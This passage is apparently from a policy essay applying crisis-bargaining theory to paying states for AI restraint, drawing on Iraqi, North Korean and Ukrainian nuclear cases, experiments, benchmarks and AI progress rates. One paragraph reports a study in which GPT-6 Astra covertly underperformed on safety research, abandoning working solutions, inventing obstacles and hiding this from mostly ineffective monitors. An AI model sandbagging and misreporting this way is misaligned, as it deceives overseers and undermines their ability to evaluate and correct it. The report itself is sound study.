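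Captured Iraqi records, including recordings of Saddam's meetings with advisers, help explain why Iraq did not correct the mistake. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on them, traces the problem to 1991. Saddam at first wanted to restart the nuclear programme but gave this up when the Security Council threatened renewed force. He then ordered officials to destroy the weapons and the evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew about.

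Iraqi leaders feared that any new admission would anger the United States and embarrass the countries that defended Iraq at the UN. They also saw little sign of the promised relief from sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that Iraq had surrendered its weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Kamil defected in 1995, and Iraq then admitted what it thought he had revealed. The new admissions proved that the earlier declarations had been false, and sanctions continued. By 1998 the Clinton administration was openly seeking Saddam's removal, which left Iraq with little to gain from cooperating.

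The chapter compares eight episodes between 1981 and 2003. It rates threats against Iraq as highly credible in all of them, but the credibility of promised relief for compliance varied. Iraq made concessions in the three episodes where the chapter rates that credibility as medium or high, and made none in four of the five where it rates it as low. In the fifth, in 2002, Iraq readmitted inspectors despite expecting little in return, but by then it had no programme left to give up. The pattern is suggestive at best, because the same researcher rated the promises and interpreted the results, but it does count against the view that harsher threats would have been enough.

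A popular explanation for Iraq's secrecy, similar to Lake's point about several audiences, is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. The chapter reports no new evidence for this in the captured records. Saddam did tell an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about exposing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the American reaction. But he was then a prisoner explaining a disaster, so the private recordings are probably more reliable.

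On this evidence, Iraq's concealment caused the immediate damage, and Iraq concealed in large part because it distrusted American promises. It hid past violations because it expected to be punished for them, rather than hiding its strength to get a better deal. A state that had secretly trained a forbidden AI model might do the same, even if it had since stopped. An agreement could reduce this danger by letting states admit past violations without losing their payments, though this is an inference from Iraq's case and not a proposal in the sources.

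Sabotage can encourage a state to hide its nuclear programme, as it did in Iraq. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor complex, destroying a programme that outsiders could see. Saddam responded by spending more on nuclear work and avoiding sensitive foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies. Israel did not begin to hear about Iraq's secret uranium enrichment until 1989, and the United States learned its full extent only after the Gulf War.

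### Evidence from many disputes

If hidden information causes conflict, states should fight less when they can observe each other better. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, writing for the Lowy Institute, describe testing this by comparing which countries had reconnaissance satellites from 1950 to 2010 with the record of militarised disputes between states. They conclude that spying from space appears to have made the world more peaceful, because it makes surprise attacks harder.

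Countries with reconnaissance satellites differ from other countries in many ways, which weakens the finding. They tend to be rich and powerful, and several have nuclear weapons, which could also discourage attacks. Satellites also reveal tanks and bases, so the finding is weak evidence about hidden resolve.

Secret alliances provide a more direct measure of private information, because a government with a secret ally knows something about its prospects in war that its rival does not. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used such alliances to test whether private information leads to conflict, and found that it does. But a government that already expects a war has more reason to seek a secret ally, so that expectation may explain some of the relationship.

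### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid these problems by controlling who knows what. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Colin Camerer, Gideon Nave and Alec Smith (2019) had pairs of people divide a sum of between $1 and $6 that only one of them knew. They had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's payment, and if they failed, neither got anything.

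As in the bargaining models, if agreement were guaranteed, the uninformed player would get the same payment whatever the amount, and so no more than $1. To get more, the uninformed player has to refuse some low offers, including some from people who are telling the truth. Disagreements should therefore be most common when the amount really is small, and the experiment confirmed this.

In the running example, the restraining state whose option is worth 60 is like an honest player with only $1 to divide.

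Camerer and colleagues also trained a computer program to predict disagreements from the players' early bargaining moves. It did about as well as a prediction based on the hidden amount, and combining the two worked better still. This qualifies Gartzke's argument, because an observer could use clues from the bargaining itself, although fully rational players should have noticed them too and adjusted their offers. Someone watching real negotiations closely might similarly predict failure better than the theory suggests.

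*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), by Alessandra Casella, Evan Friedman and Manuel Perez Archila, describes an experiment in which pairs of subjects negotiated over a shared resource. Each subject's strength, which only that subject knew, affected what both would get if they fought. Before negotiating, subjects sent messages about their strength, and they could lie. In one version they sent the messages to each other, and in another they sent them to a mediator, who then recommended a division.

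In theory, a mediator can make peace more likely even without money or the power to enforce a decision. Experimental subjects told the mediator the truth more often than they told each other, but peace was no more frequent, even when the mediator was a computer following the best possible procedure. That procedure works only if almost everyone is honest, and even small departures from honesty removed its advantage. The subjects who lied earned at least as much as they would have under the ideal outcome, so lying was not a mistake.

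So more honest communication does not necessarily produce more agreement. This weakens the case for having a neutral body collect confidential reports on AI programmes, unless that body can also check them. Because both experiments involved small sums and participants risked nothing worse than a missed payment, they test the theory's logic better than they test how governments behave. But they show that hidden information can prevent agreement even when nobody can break a promise later, which is very hard to establish by studying wars.

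### When a nuclear programme earns a payment

States have sometimes paid others not to build nuclear weapons. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, model such bargains between a state that may be developing the bomb and another that cannot fully observe its progress. The timing of a deal depends on how close the paying state thinks the programme is to success. If it thinks the bomb is far away, it has little reason to offer much.

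Suppose a rival's bomb would mean a loss of 100 for the paying state, and a deal that prevented the bomb for one year would cost 20. If the paying state sees a 5 per cent chance that the rival will succeed this year, its expected loss from waiting is 5, so it waits. If it sees a 30 per cent chance, its expected loss is 30, so it makes an offer. It makes an offer only when its estimate passes 20 per cent, whatever the true state of the programme.

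A state that wants to be paid therefore has a reason to look close to the bomb. But a rival alarmed enough to offer payment may also be alarmed enough to attack, which gives the state a reason to feign weakness. If the rival underestimates the state's progress, it may still be waiting when the state tests a weapon.

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used their ability to build a bomb to win concessions from a superpower. Volpe finds that a state is in the best bargaining position around the point at which it becomes able to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the material for a bomb. A state with no means of making this material cannot credibly threaten to build a weapon, while one that is nearly finished can make the threat but cannot convincingly promise to stop.

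Stafford and Trager's model also favours a middle position, but they worry that the leader will stop paying, while Volpe is concerned with whether the paying state can believe the restraining state. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. Japan and West Germany were American allies that depended on the United States for defence, so North Korea and Iran are better guides to a bargain between rivals.

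### North Korea's Agreed Framework

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done more than it admitted. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past production. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

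The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but in October 1994 signed a deal known as the Agreed Framework.

| What the two sides promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant under inspection | The freeze lasted until December 2002 |
| North Korea would account fully for its past activity before it received key reactor parts | It never did |
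| The United States would arrange two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
| The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | The oil often came late, and stopped after November 2002 |
| The two governments would move towards normal relations | Washington eased some sanctions but never opened an embassy |

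The compensation was large for what North Korea gave up. The new reactors would have had a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, compared with about 255 for the reactor it shut down and the two it stopped building. The new reactors would also have been less convenient for making weapons material.

The main thing North Korea concealed during the deal was its work on uranium enrichment. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuge technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which gave it a second route to a bomb. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. They said the North Koreans had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern enrichment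 plant.

Concealment therefore helped end the deal, but doubts about payment may have encouraged the concealment. Within weeks of the signing, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them opposed paying for the oil. The reactors fell years behind schedule. North Korea may have started enriching uranium because it doubted that the reactors would ever arrive, or it may have planned to cheat from the start. The order of events fits both explanations, and North Korea's archives remain closed.

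An exaggerated threat did less harm in North Korea's case. The country understated its plutonium in 1992, and the gap between its declaration and the inspectors' findings made the programme look more alarming than an honest declaration might have, which attracted a generous offer. The deal also fits Volpe's argument, since North Korea could then make plutonium but had not tested a weapon. After its 2006 test, it reached further agreements with the United States, and they collapsed as well.

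The Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which critics overlook when they call it a failure. Inspectors could verify the freeze well because they knew where to look. A limit on large AI training runs might similarly stop the activity it covers while a government looks for another way to reach the same capability.

### Ukraine's Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, along with several thousand smaller ones that it sent to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine could probably have gained control of the strategic warheads eventually, but at great expense and against the wishes of Washington and Moscow.

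Ukraine asked for money, recognition of its borders and legally binding security guarantees. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would take back the warheads and compensate Ukraine with fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. In the first ten months Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads in return for fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so neither side had to complete its part before the other began. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

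The security guarantees were harder to obtain. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because they did not want to commit the United States to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

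Misrepresentation did little damage in Ukraine's case. The United States and Russia knew roughly how many strategic warheads there were, since Soviet and American negotiators had just counted them for an arms control treaty. Ukraine may have exaggerated its willingness to keep the weapons, but this only raised the price. The fuel and the dismantling money arrived in instalments, and the parties largely kept that part of the bargain. Ukraine had no comparable way to enforce the security promises after the last warhead had gone. In 1993, the political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because no one else would reliably protect it from Russia.

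Ukraine may still have been right to accept the deal. If it had kept the weapons, it would have lost Western support while its economy was collapsing, and it might not have been able to maintain them. But other governments have grown wary of promises made in return for disarmament. North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose leader was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. A government considering payment for AI restraint would have Ukraine and Libya in mind.

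### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Ukraine's warheads and North Korea's fuel rods were physical objects that inspectors could count. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which a state could surrender or let others monitor. But a state that hands over a trained model's weights can keep a copy, so it cannot give up a model as conclusively as Ukraine gave up its arsenal.

A nuclear programme also has a definite milestone, which is having enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. A paying state can estimate how close the programme is to that milestone, which also gives Volpe's middle position a fairly clear boundary. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so two governments might accept the same facts about an AI programme and still disagree over whether it was close to anything worth paying to prevent.

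A state would usually give up much more by restraining its AI development than North Korea did by freezing its reactors. Those reactors had little value apart from weapons, and new reactors could more than replace their electricity. Frontier models already earn large revenues and may earn far more, which raises the price of restraint and makes that price easier to exaggerate.

Nuclear deals have mostly involved a superpower and a much weaker state. The United States could threaten North Korea with sanctions and air strikes, and could pay it at little cost to the American economy. China is a nuclear power with a large economy of its own, so threatening it would be riskier and paying for its restraint would cost more.

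## When a state does not know its own AI capability

Bargaining theory usually assumes that each party knows its own type and only the other side has to guess it. North Korea's leaders, for example, knew roughly how much plutonium they had, whatever they told the inspectors. A government with a frontier AI programme may have to guess at its own capability, because even a model's developer cannot be sure what the model can do, and knows still less about its successor.

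In the running example, the restraining state's option to develop is worth either 20 or 60. The two governments could be in any of three situations:

- **One side knows.** The restraining state has tested its models and knows which value is right. The paying state does not.
- **Neither side knows.** Both governments have seen the same test results, and both put the chance that the option is worth 60 at 40 per cent.
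- **Both know the same facts and read them differently.** From identical test results, the restraining state's experts put that chance at 90 per cent, while the paying state's experts put it at 10.

Private information in Fearon's sense exists only when one side knows something the other does not. The governments could share that information by opening their files to each other, but this would change nothing if neither side knew, or if they disagreed about facts they both already had.

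### The dispute over the common prior

Fearon's theory does not allow fully rational states to disagree about shared facts, because it assumes common priors. *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2005) defines this to mean that all players begin with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world. They then revise these by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Aumann's proof that rational people cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" depends on this shared starting point.

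When military analysts in two countries draw different conclusions from the same information, Fearon attributes the disagreement to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for reasoning limited by how much complexity people can handle. A perfect reasoner would reach the one right answer from the evidence, so if two analysts disagree, at least one has reasoned imperfectly.

In *Classical Realism in World Politics* (2023), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner repeats an objection to this view, first made in 2000, that thoughtful and dispassionate experts with identical information routinely disagree about what will happen. Anyone can work out that two dice will total five one time in nine, but nobody can work out the odds of a war that way, because nobody knows the underlying probabilities. Leaders have to rely on their own theories of how world politics works, and these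 theories differ.

Kirshner traces Fearon's assumption to the rational expectations school of macroeconomics, whose models assume that everyone understands the economy in the same, essentially correct way. Kirshner concludes that Fearon's approach cannot work at all if rival theories of war persist. This seems too strong, because a government with a secret could still gain by bluffing even if its opponent also had a different theory of war. But Kirshner identifies another way for talks to fail, which honest disclosure would not prevent.

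*Bargaining and the Nature of War*, by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam (2004), models war as a series of battles that push the two sides by chance towards one outcome or the other, with bargaining along the way. The two nations begin with different beliefs about who would eventually win. In the model, a later dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war. If fighting does break out again, it tends to be shorter when the previous war was longer and more costly. Presumably the long war has left the two sides disagreeing less about who would win.

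Fey and Ramsay replied that such disagreements can arise even with a common prior. In their example, countries A and B watch a new weapon being used in a foreign war. There are six equally likely possibilities, and A would defeat B only in possibilities 1 and 2. Possibility 2 is the true one. Both countries learn from the foreign war that 3 and 4 are false. Each also draws on its own military history and advisers, which let A narrow the possibilities to 2 and 6, and B to 2, 5 and 6. A therefore gives itself a one-in-two chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at one in three.

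Suppose both then learn that possibility 6 is false. A becomes certain that it would win, while B raises its estimate of A's chance only to one half. This widens the gap between their estimates, although both are rational and began with the same prior. The two would have to agree, however, if their estimates became common knowledge.

Fey and Ramsay count education, culture and life experience as information, and ask what a difference in priors could be if it comes from none of these. They argue that saying nations fight because their priors differ is like saying they fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* that their own approach was useful for their question of how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements through war.

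Fey and Ramsay have shown that the common prior assumption is more flexible than its critics supposed, but only by stretching the meaning of information to include things like a general's thirty years of experience, which cannot be written down and handed to the other side. It hardly matters to a negotiator whether theorists call that experience private information or a different prior, because exchanging documents will not settle the argument in either case. Their defence is still useful as a warning that a government that says it merely reads the evidence differently may be hiding some of it.

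### How well developers can measure their own models

A developer can test a model for months before anyone outside sees it, but the results depend heavily on the test method. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to figures from the foundation that runs the benchmark, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

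The foundation had found an even wider gap with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two setups differ. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, so the model can build on its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one, at a cost of about $19,000.

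The standard score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. It was 38.6 per cent at the medium setting and 62.7 at the maximum, while the adapted scores at the same settings were all above 98. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the foundation revised five of its metrics after the launch.

A foreign government that ran only the standard test would have underestimated both models, as would a developer that had not thought to preserve the reasoning. A test shows what a model can do with the best method anyone has tried, and someone may later find a better method without changing the model. Measured progress also depends on the setup. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard setup and by 0.1 points on the adapted one, where it had almost no room left to rise.

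Even when an index combines many benchmarks, models with similar scores can perform differently on real work. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

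*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had already suggested why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones, so the scores are a poor measure of how either compares with a person. Designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. That earlier round used 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent.

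Other tests of economically valuable work produced different rankings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar profile for GPT-6 Astra, which scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

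All these models are public, so no one is hiding the facts in dispute. Two governments could accept all these scores and still disagree about which country was ahead. A government that feared AI speeding up AI development might give most weight to software engineering, while one that feared biological weapons would give more weight to other scores. This disagreement is close to what Kirshner describes, although the experts here are partly measuring different things.

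A score can also be too low because the model has not done its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented it as capabilities research. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

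The finding covers one model and some kinds of research, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. But a test of whether a model could help build a weapon might well raise similar doubts, and that is the sort of ability another government would most want to know about. A developer could then understate its model's capability to its own government and to others without lying.

Developers still know much more than outsiders, and OpenAI's own setup produced the perfect score. In a real negotiation, each country would probably know things about the systems it has built that the others don't, but no country would fully know what those systems can do.

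### What shared ignorance does to a bargain

The running example shows that ignorance can help. The rest of this argument is an inference, and its numbers are invented. If neither government knows whether the option is worth 20 or 60, a risk-neutral restraining state will treat it as worth the average, 36. The paying state can offer 36, be sure of a deal, and keep 80 − 36 = 44. When only the restraining state knew the value, the paying state averaged 36. Shared ignorance therefore makes the paying state better off by 8, while the restraining state averages 36 in both cases.

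A government cannot conceal a test result it does not have, so there should be less bluffing about present systems. It can still bluff about its resolve or pretend to be ignorant. A state that had discovered its option was worth only 20 would claim not to know, because a state believed to be ignorant is offered 36. A state that tested its models secretly could accept 36 if the value was low and refuse if it was high, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 60 = 45.6.

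A paying state that suspected secret testing would go back to offering 20, and the talks would again fail 40 per cent of the time. Ignorance helps only while each side believes the other is ignorant too. Two governments might do best to settle early, much as people buy health insurance before they have a diagnosis. But the restraining state might later find that it had given up 60 in return for 36, and be tempted to break the deal.

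Shared ignorance about the future is more likely to lead to disagreement, because no test can show what a programme would achieve in three years. Each government has to rely on its experts' theories, and a negotiator can choose the experts whose forecasts support their position. Those experts may be sincere, which makes their forecasts harder to discredit than a bluff.

The earlier example of weak and strong programmes shows how such a disagreement could prevent a deal. A weak programme is worth 20 to the restraining state, and stopping it is worth 50 to the paying state. For a strong programme the figures are 60 and 100. If the governments agree on the chance that the programme will prove strong, some price always suits both, whatever that chance is. Suppose instead that the restraining state puts it at 90 per cent and the paying state at 10:

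- The restraining state wants at least 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56.
- The paying state will pay at most 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55.

If the two states' estimates are very far apart, no price is acceptable to both, even though neither has hidden anything. Estimates of 70 and 20 per cent would still allow a deal, because the restraining state would want 48 and the paying state would pay up to 60.

The governments could overcome even the wider disagreement by making part of the payment depend on later events. The paying state might pay 25 now and 40 more if the programme proved strong. The restraining state, which puts the chance of that at 0.9, would expect to receive 25 + 0.9 × 40 = 61. The paying state, which puts it at 0.1, would expect to pay only 25 + 0.1 × 40 = 29, so both would like the terms. The arrangement would also discourage bluffing, since a state that knew its programme was weak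 could not expect the extra 40.

But someone would have to decide how strong a programme would have been if it had continued. The governments could use the progress of similar programmes elsewhere as a guide, but they would have to agree on how to measure that progress. If the extra payment depended on a score of 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify on one setup and fall well short on the other.

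Ignorance may be less helpful in a military crisis than in a negotiation over price. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree with one another about where the main danger lies. Sarah Kreps argues that it lies in a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states might misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. Part of this uncertainty comes from ordinary private information, which a rival could in principle reveal.

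In a chapter of the same collection, Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, partly because no one could test such a complex operation in the real world. A state whose AI could plan the attack would therefore not know whether the plan would work, so it could not reveal the answer to a rival. That uncertainty should make its leaders cautious. But the rival would not know either, and Karl Mueller warns in another chapter that fear of such a strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike was technically impossible.

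### Companies and governments as separate players

The theory also treats each state as a single player. Fearon acknowledges in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject.

This simplification matters more for AI, because most of the relevant knowledge is held by companies whose investors and customers want to hear that their models are powerful, and whose regulators want to hear that they are safe. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work", but the model fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Launch announcements are advertising, so they are a poor guide to capability for a foreign government.

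A securities filing is better evidence, because American law penalises companies whose filings mislead investors. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the acceleration is observed or only expected. Anthropic said in the filing that it had met the threshold, and that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

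A Chinese official could read this statement as a warning that Anthropic was about to pull further ahead. But the company also had reasons to make it that were unrelated to China, since investors may welcome rapid progress and lawyers would rather disclose a risk too early than too late. The statement was also a forecast and, even after METR's estimate of a marked acceleration, was not based on what the company's existing models had done.

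If a company knows what its AI is worth and its own government does not, a deal between governments may depend on who can refuse it. Suppose, as another inference from the running example, that only the company knows whether the option is worth 20 or 60. It has reason to tell its government 60 either way, particularly if it expects to receive the compensation. A government that ignored the claim and could order the company to stop would accept 36, so the two governments could always agree. If the company could refuse, it would reject 36 whenever its option was worth 60, and the original problem would return. A government that knew less than its companies but could overrule them might therefore find it easier to make a deal, though some companies would lose heavily.

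Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that an American government could not count on such obedience. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

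The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

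The dispute is about how the military may use Claude, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if Washington ordered a company to stop developing AI. The government has shown that it can punish a developer, but the company kept to its terms and sued. A foreign state paying for American restraint would have to consider whether companies would comply and, if they refused, how long the courts would take to rule. Chinese companies probably have less room to resist their government, but Beijing may still not know what their models can do.

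One response is to bring the companies into the agreement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as higher prices from government customers and continued access to valuable markets. A deal for paid restraint could also pay developers directly, although Vaynman and Volpe do not propose this. Each company would then have private information about what it was giving up and a reason to exaggerate it.

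## When capability changes while the parties are talking

A government that cannot trust a rival's statements can still learn from how the rival responds to offers. If the rival refuses one, the government knows a little more about the rival's price. Learning this way takes time, so it works only if what the rival is hiding stays roughly the same during the talks. Unlike the size of an army, which might stay the same for that long, the strength of a frontier AI programme may change before the talks end.

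### What a refusal reveals

In most versions of the running example, the paying state makes a single offer. Suppose instead that it can keep making offers and cannot promise to stop, and that each round of delay halves the value of a deal to both governments. Restraint is still worth 80 to the paying state. The restraining state's option is worth 20 with probability 0.6 (the low type) and 60 otherwise (the high type).

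If the restraining state turns down an offer that the low type should have accepted, the paying state will conclude that it faces the high type and offer 60. The low type knows that by waiting it would therefore gain 60 − 20 = 40 one round late, which is worth 20 to it today, so it will not accept less than 20 + 20 = 40 at the start. The paying state therefore opens with 40, which the low type accepts and the high type refuses. A refusal raises the paying state's estimate that it faces the high type from 40 per cent to certainty, so it then offers 60, and the high type accepts.

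Both types get a deal, though the high type's comes late. The two governments lose an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 from the delay, half the average loss from a single final offer of 20. The paying state does worse than with the final offer, averaging 28 instead of 36, because the low type can now hold out for more.

With more than two types, the offers rise in steps, and each refusal makes it less likely that the party refusing is one of the types with the least to give up. This process can be slow. *Brook No Compromise* (Yao 2024) models two factions that prefer different reforms and must agree on one to escape a status quo neither likes. In the model, even players willing to compromise hold back while they wait for better information, and they wait longer when they cannot easily tell how willing the other side is.

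### Delay instead of war

In Fearon's model, a refused offer means war. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2008) questions this, because both sides know that war is wasteful and could keep talking. Many real crises end after several offers. In 1911, for example, after Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, its foreign minister demanded all of the French Congo and later settled for much less.

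Powell had already studied a model with counteroffers, but there too the first offer led either to agreement or to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar trace this to a technical detail. In Powell's model, a state can go to war only in a round when the other side makes the offer, so a dissatisfied state has no leverage when it makes its own proposal. Leventoğlu and Tarar instead let either side go to war in any round.

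The $100 bargain can show what changes. Suppose the parties divide $100 every round, B currently gets $10, and the odds of winning a war are even. War would cost A $20 a round and B either $20 or $5, so war is worth $30 a round to a weakly resolved B and $45 to a tough one. If B refuses an offer and waits, it gets $10 for one more round. It can then demand as much as $70 a round, because A could expect only $30 from war. If B values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, waiting is worth an average of

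10(1 − δ) + 70δ.

A tough B prefers this to $45 if δ is at least 35/60, or about 0.58. Above that level, there is an equilibrium in which neither type of B fights, however likely A thinks it is that B is tough. If A is at least as patient as B, it makes an acceptable offer immediately. If A is less patient, it makes a low offer to keep the status quo for one more round, B refuses, and they settle in the next round.

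Private information therefore need not cause war if the dissatisfied side is patient enough. War becomes a risk again when that side's leader expects to lose office soon, or when each round of offers takes a long time. A tough B that values a dollar next year at 50 cents today would fight if each round took a year. If each round took six months, it would value a dollar in the next round at about 71 cents and would wait.

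The model also has equilibria that end in war, so the result does not prove that patient states avoid war. Leventoğlu and Tarar find those equilibria less plausible, since a patient and tough B would fight only if it expected no share of the gains from peace. Their result also concerns hidden costs of fighting, and hidden strength may be harder to deal with.

We can infer that talks about AI restraint would be more likely to drag on than to break down, as with mutual optimism. The harm would depend on what happened during the delay.

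The six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, one of Leventoğlu and Tarar's own examples, show the danger. The talks began in 2003 and produced an agreement in February 2007 after many offers and counteroffers. The parties avoided war, but North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon four months before the agreement.

### What delay costs when the stakes grow

Leventoğlu and Tarar leave growing stakes out of their model, though they note that a state may be tempted to attack early if its rival is mobilising or finding allies. Suppose that in the $100 bargain, B's chance of winning will fall from 50 to 30 per cent by the next round. The most B could then demand is $40, so a tough B will wait only if δ is at least 35/40, or about 0.88. If its chance will fall to 25 per cent or less, a tough B will not wait however patient it is, which is the logic of preventive war.

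In paid restraint, delay can make a deal impossible even without any threat of war. Suppose the high type's option is worth 60 at the start and doubles in value every year, while restraint remains worth 80 to the paying state. The option passes 80 after five months. If the paying state spends six months testing whether a low offer will succeed, no price will suit both sides any longer.

If the low type understood this, it could no longer hold out for 60, because the paying state would never offer that much. The paying state could make a low opening offer, and the talks would fail whenever the other side was the high type. Fast growth would therefore turn a long negotiation back into something like an ultimatum.

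The value of restraint might also double, since a stronger programme is more frightening. The high type's bargaining range would then widen from 20 to 40 over the year. A deal would still be possible, but the restraining state would have spent the year doing the development the deal was meant to prevent.

### How fast AI is moving

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this was higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra predicted. Epoch AI had estimated that earlier pace at about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that pace. One model above the trend does not establish a faster one, but other measures also suggest rapid change. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported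 that in six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty.

A model's score can change even when the model stays the same. Fable 5.1 had an overall score of 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in the October figures. At the earlier pace, two points is about seven weeks of progress, so a negotiator who compared scores from different dates could mistake a revision for an advance. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

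Better algorithms, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent growth in capability, are harder for outsiders to see. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computing power.

This is twice the annual factor that Scher and colleagues cited for their treaty proposal. At the higher rate, it would take about 2.6 years, instead of just over four, before a developer under that treaty could match today's largest permitted model without being monitored.

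AI is probably also speeding up the search for better algorithms, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests. An outside observer would see nothing unusual if a laboratory got twice as much research out of the same chips.

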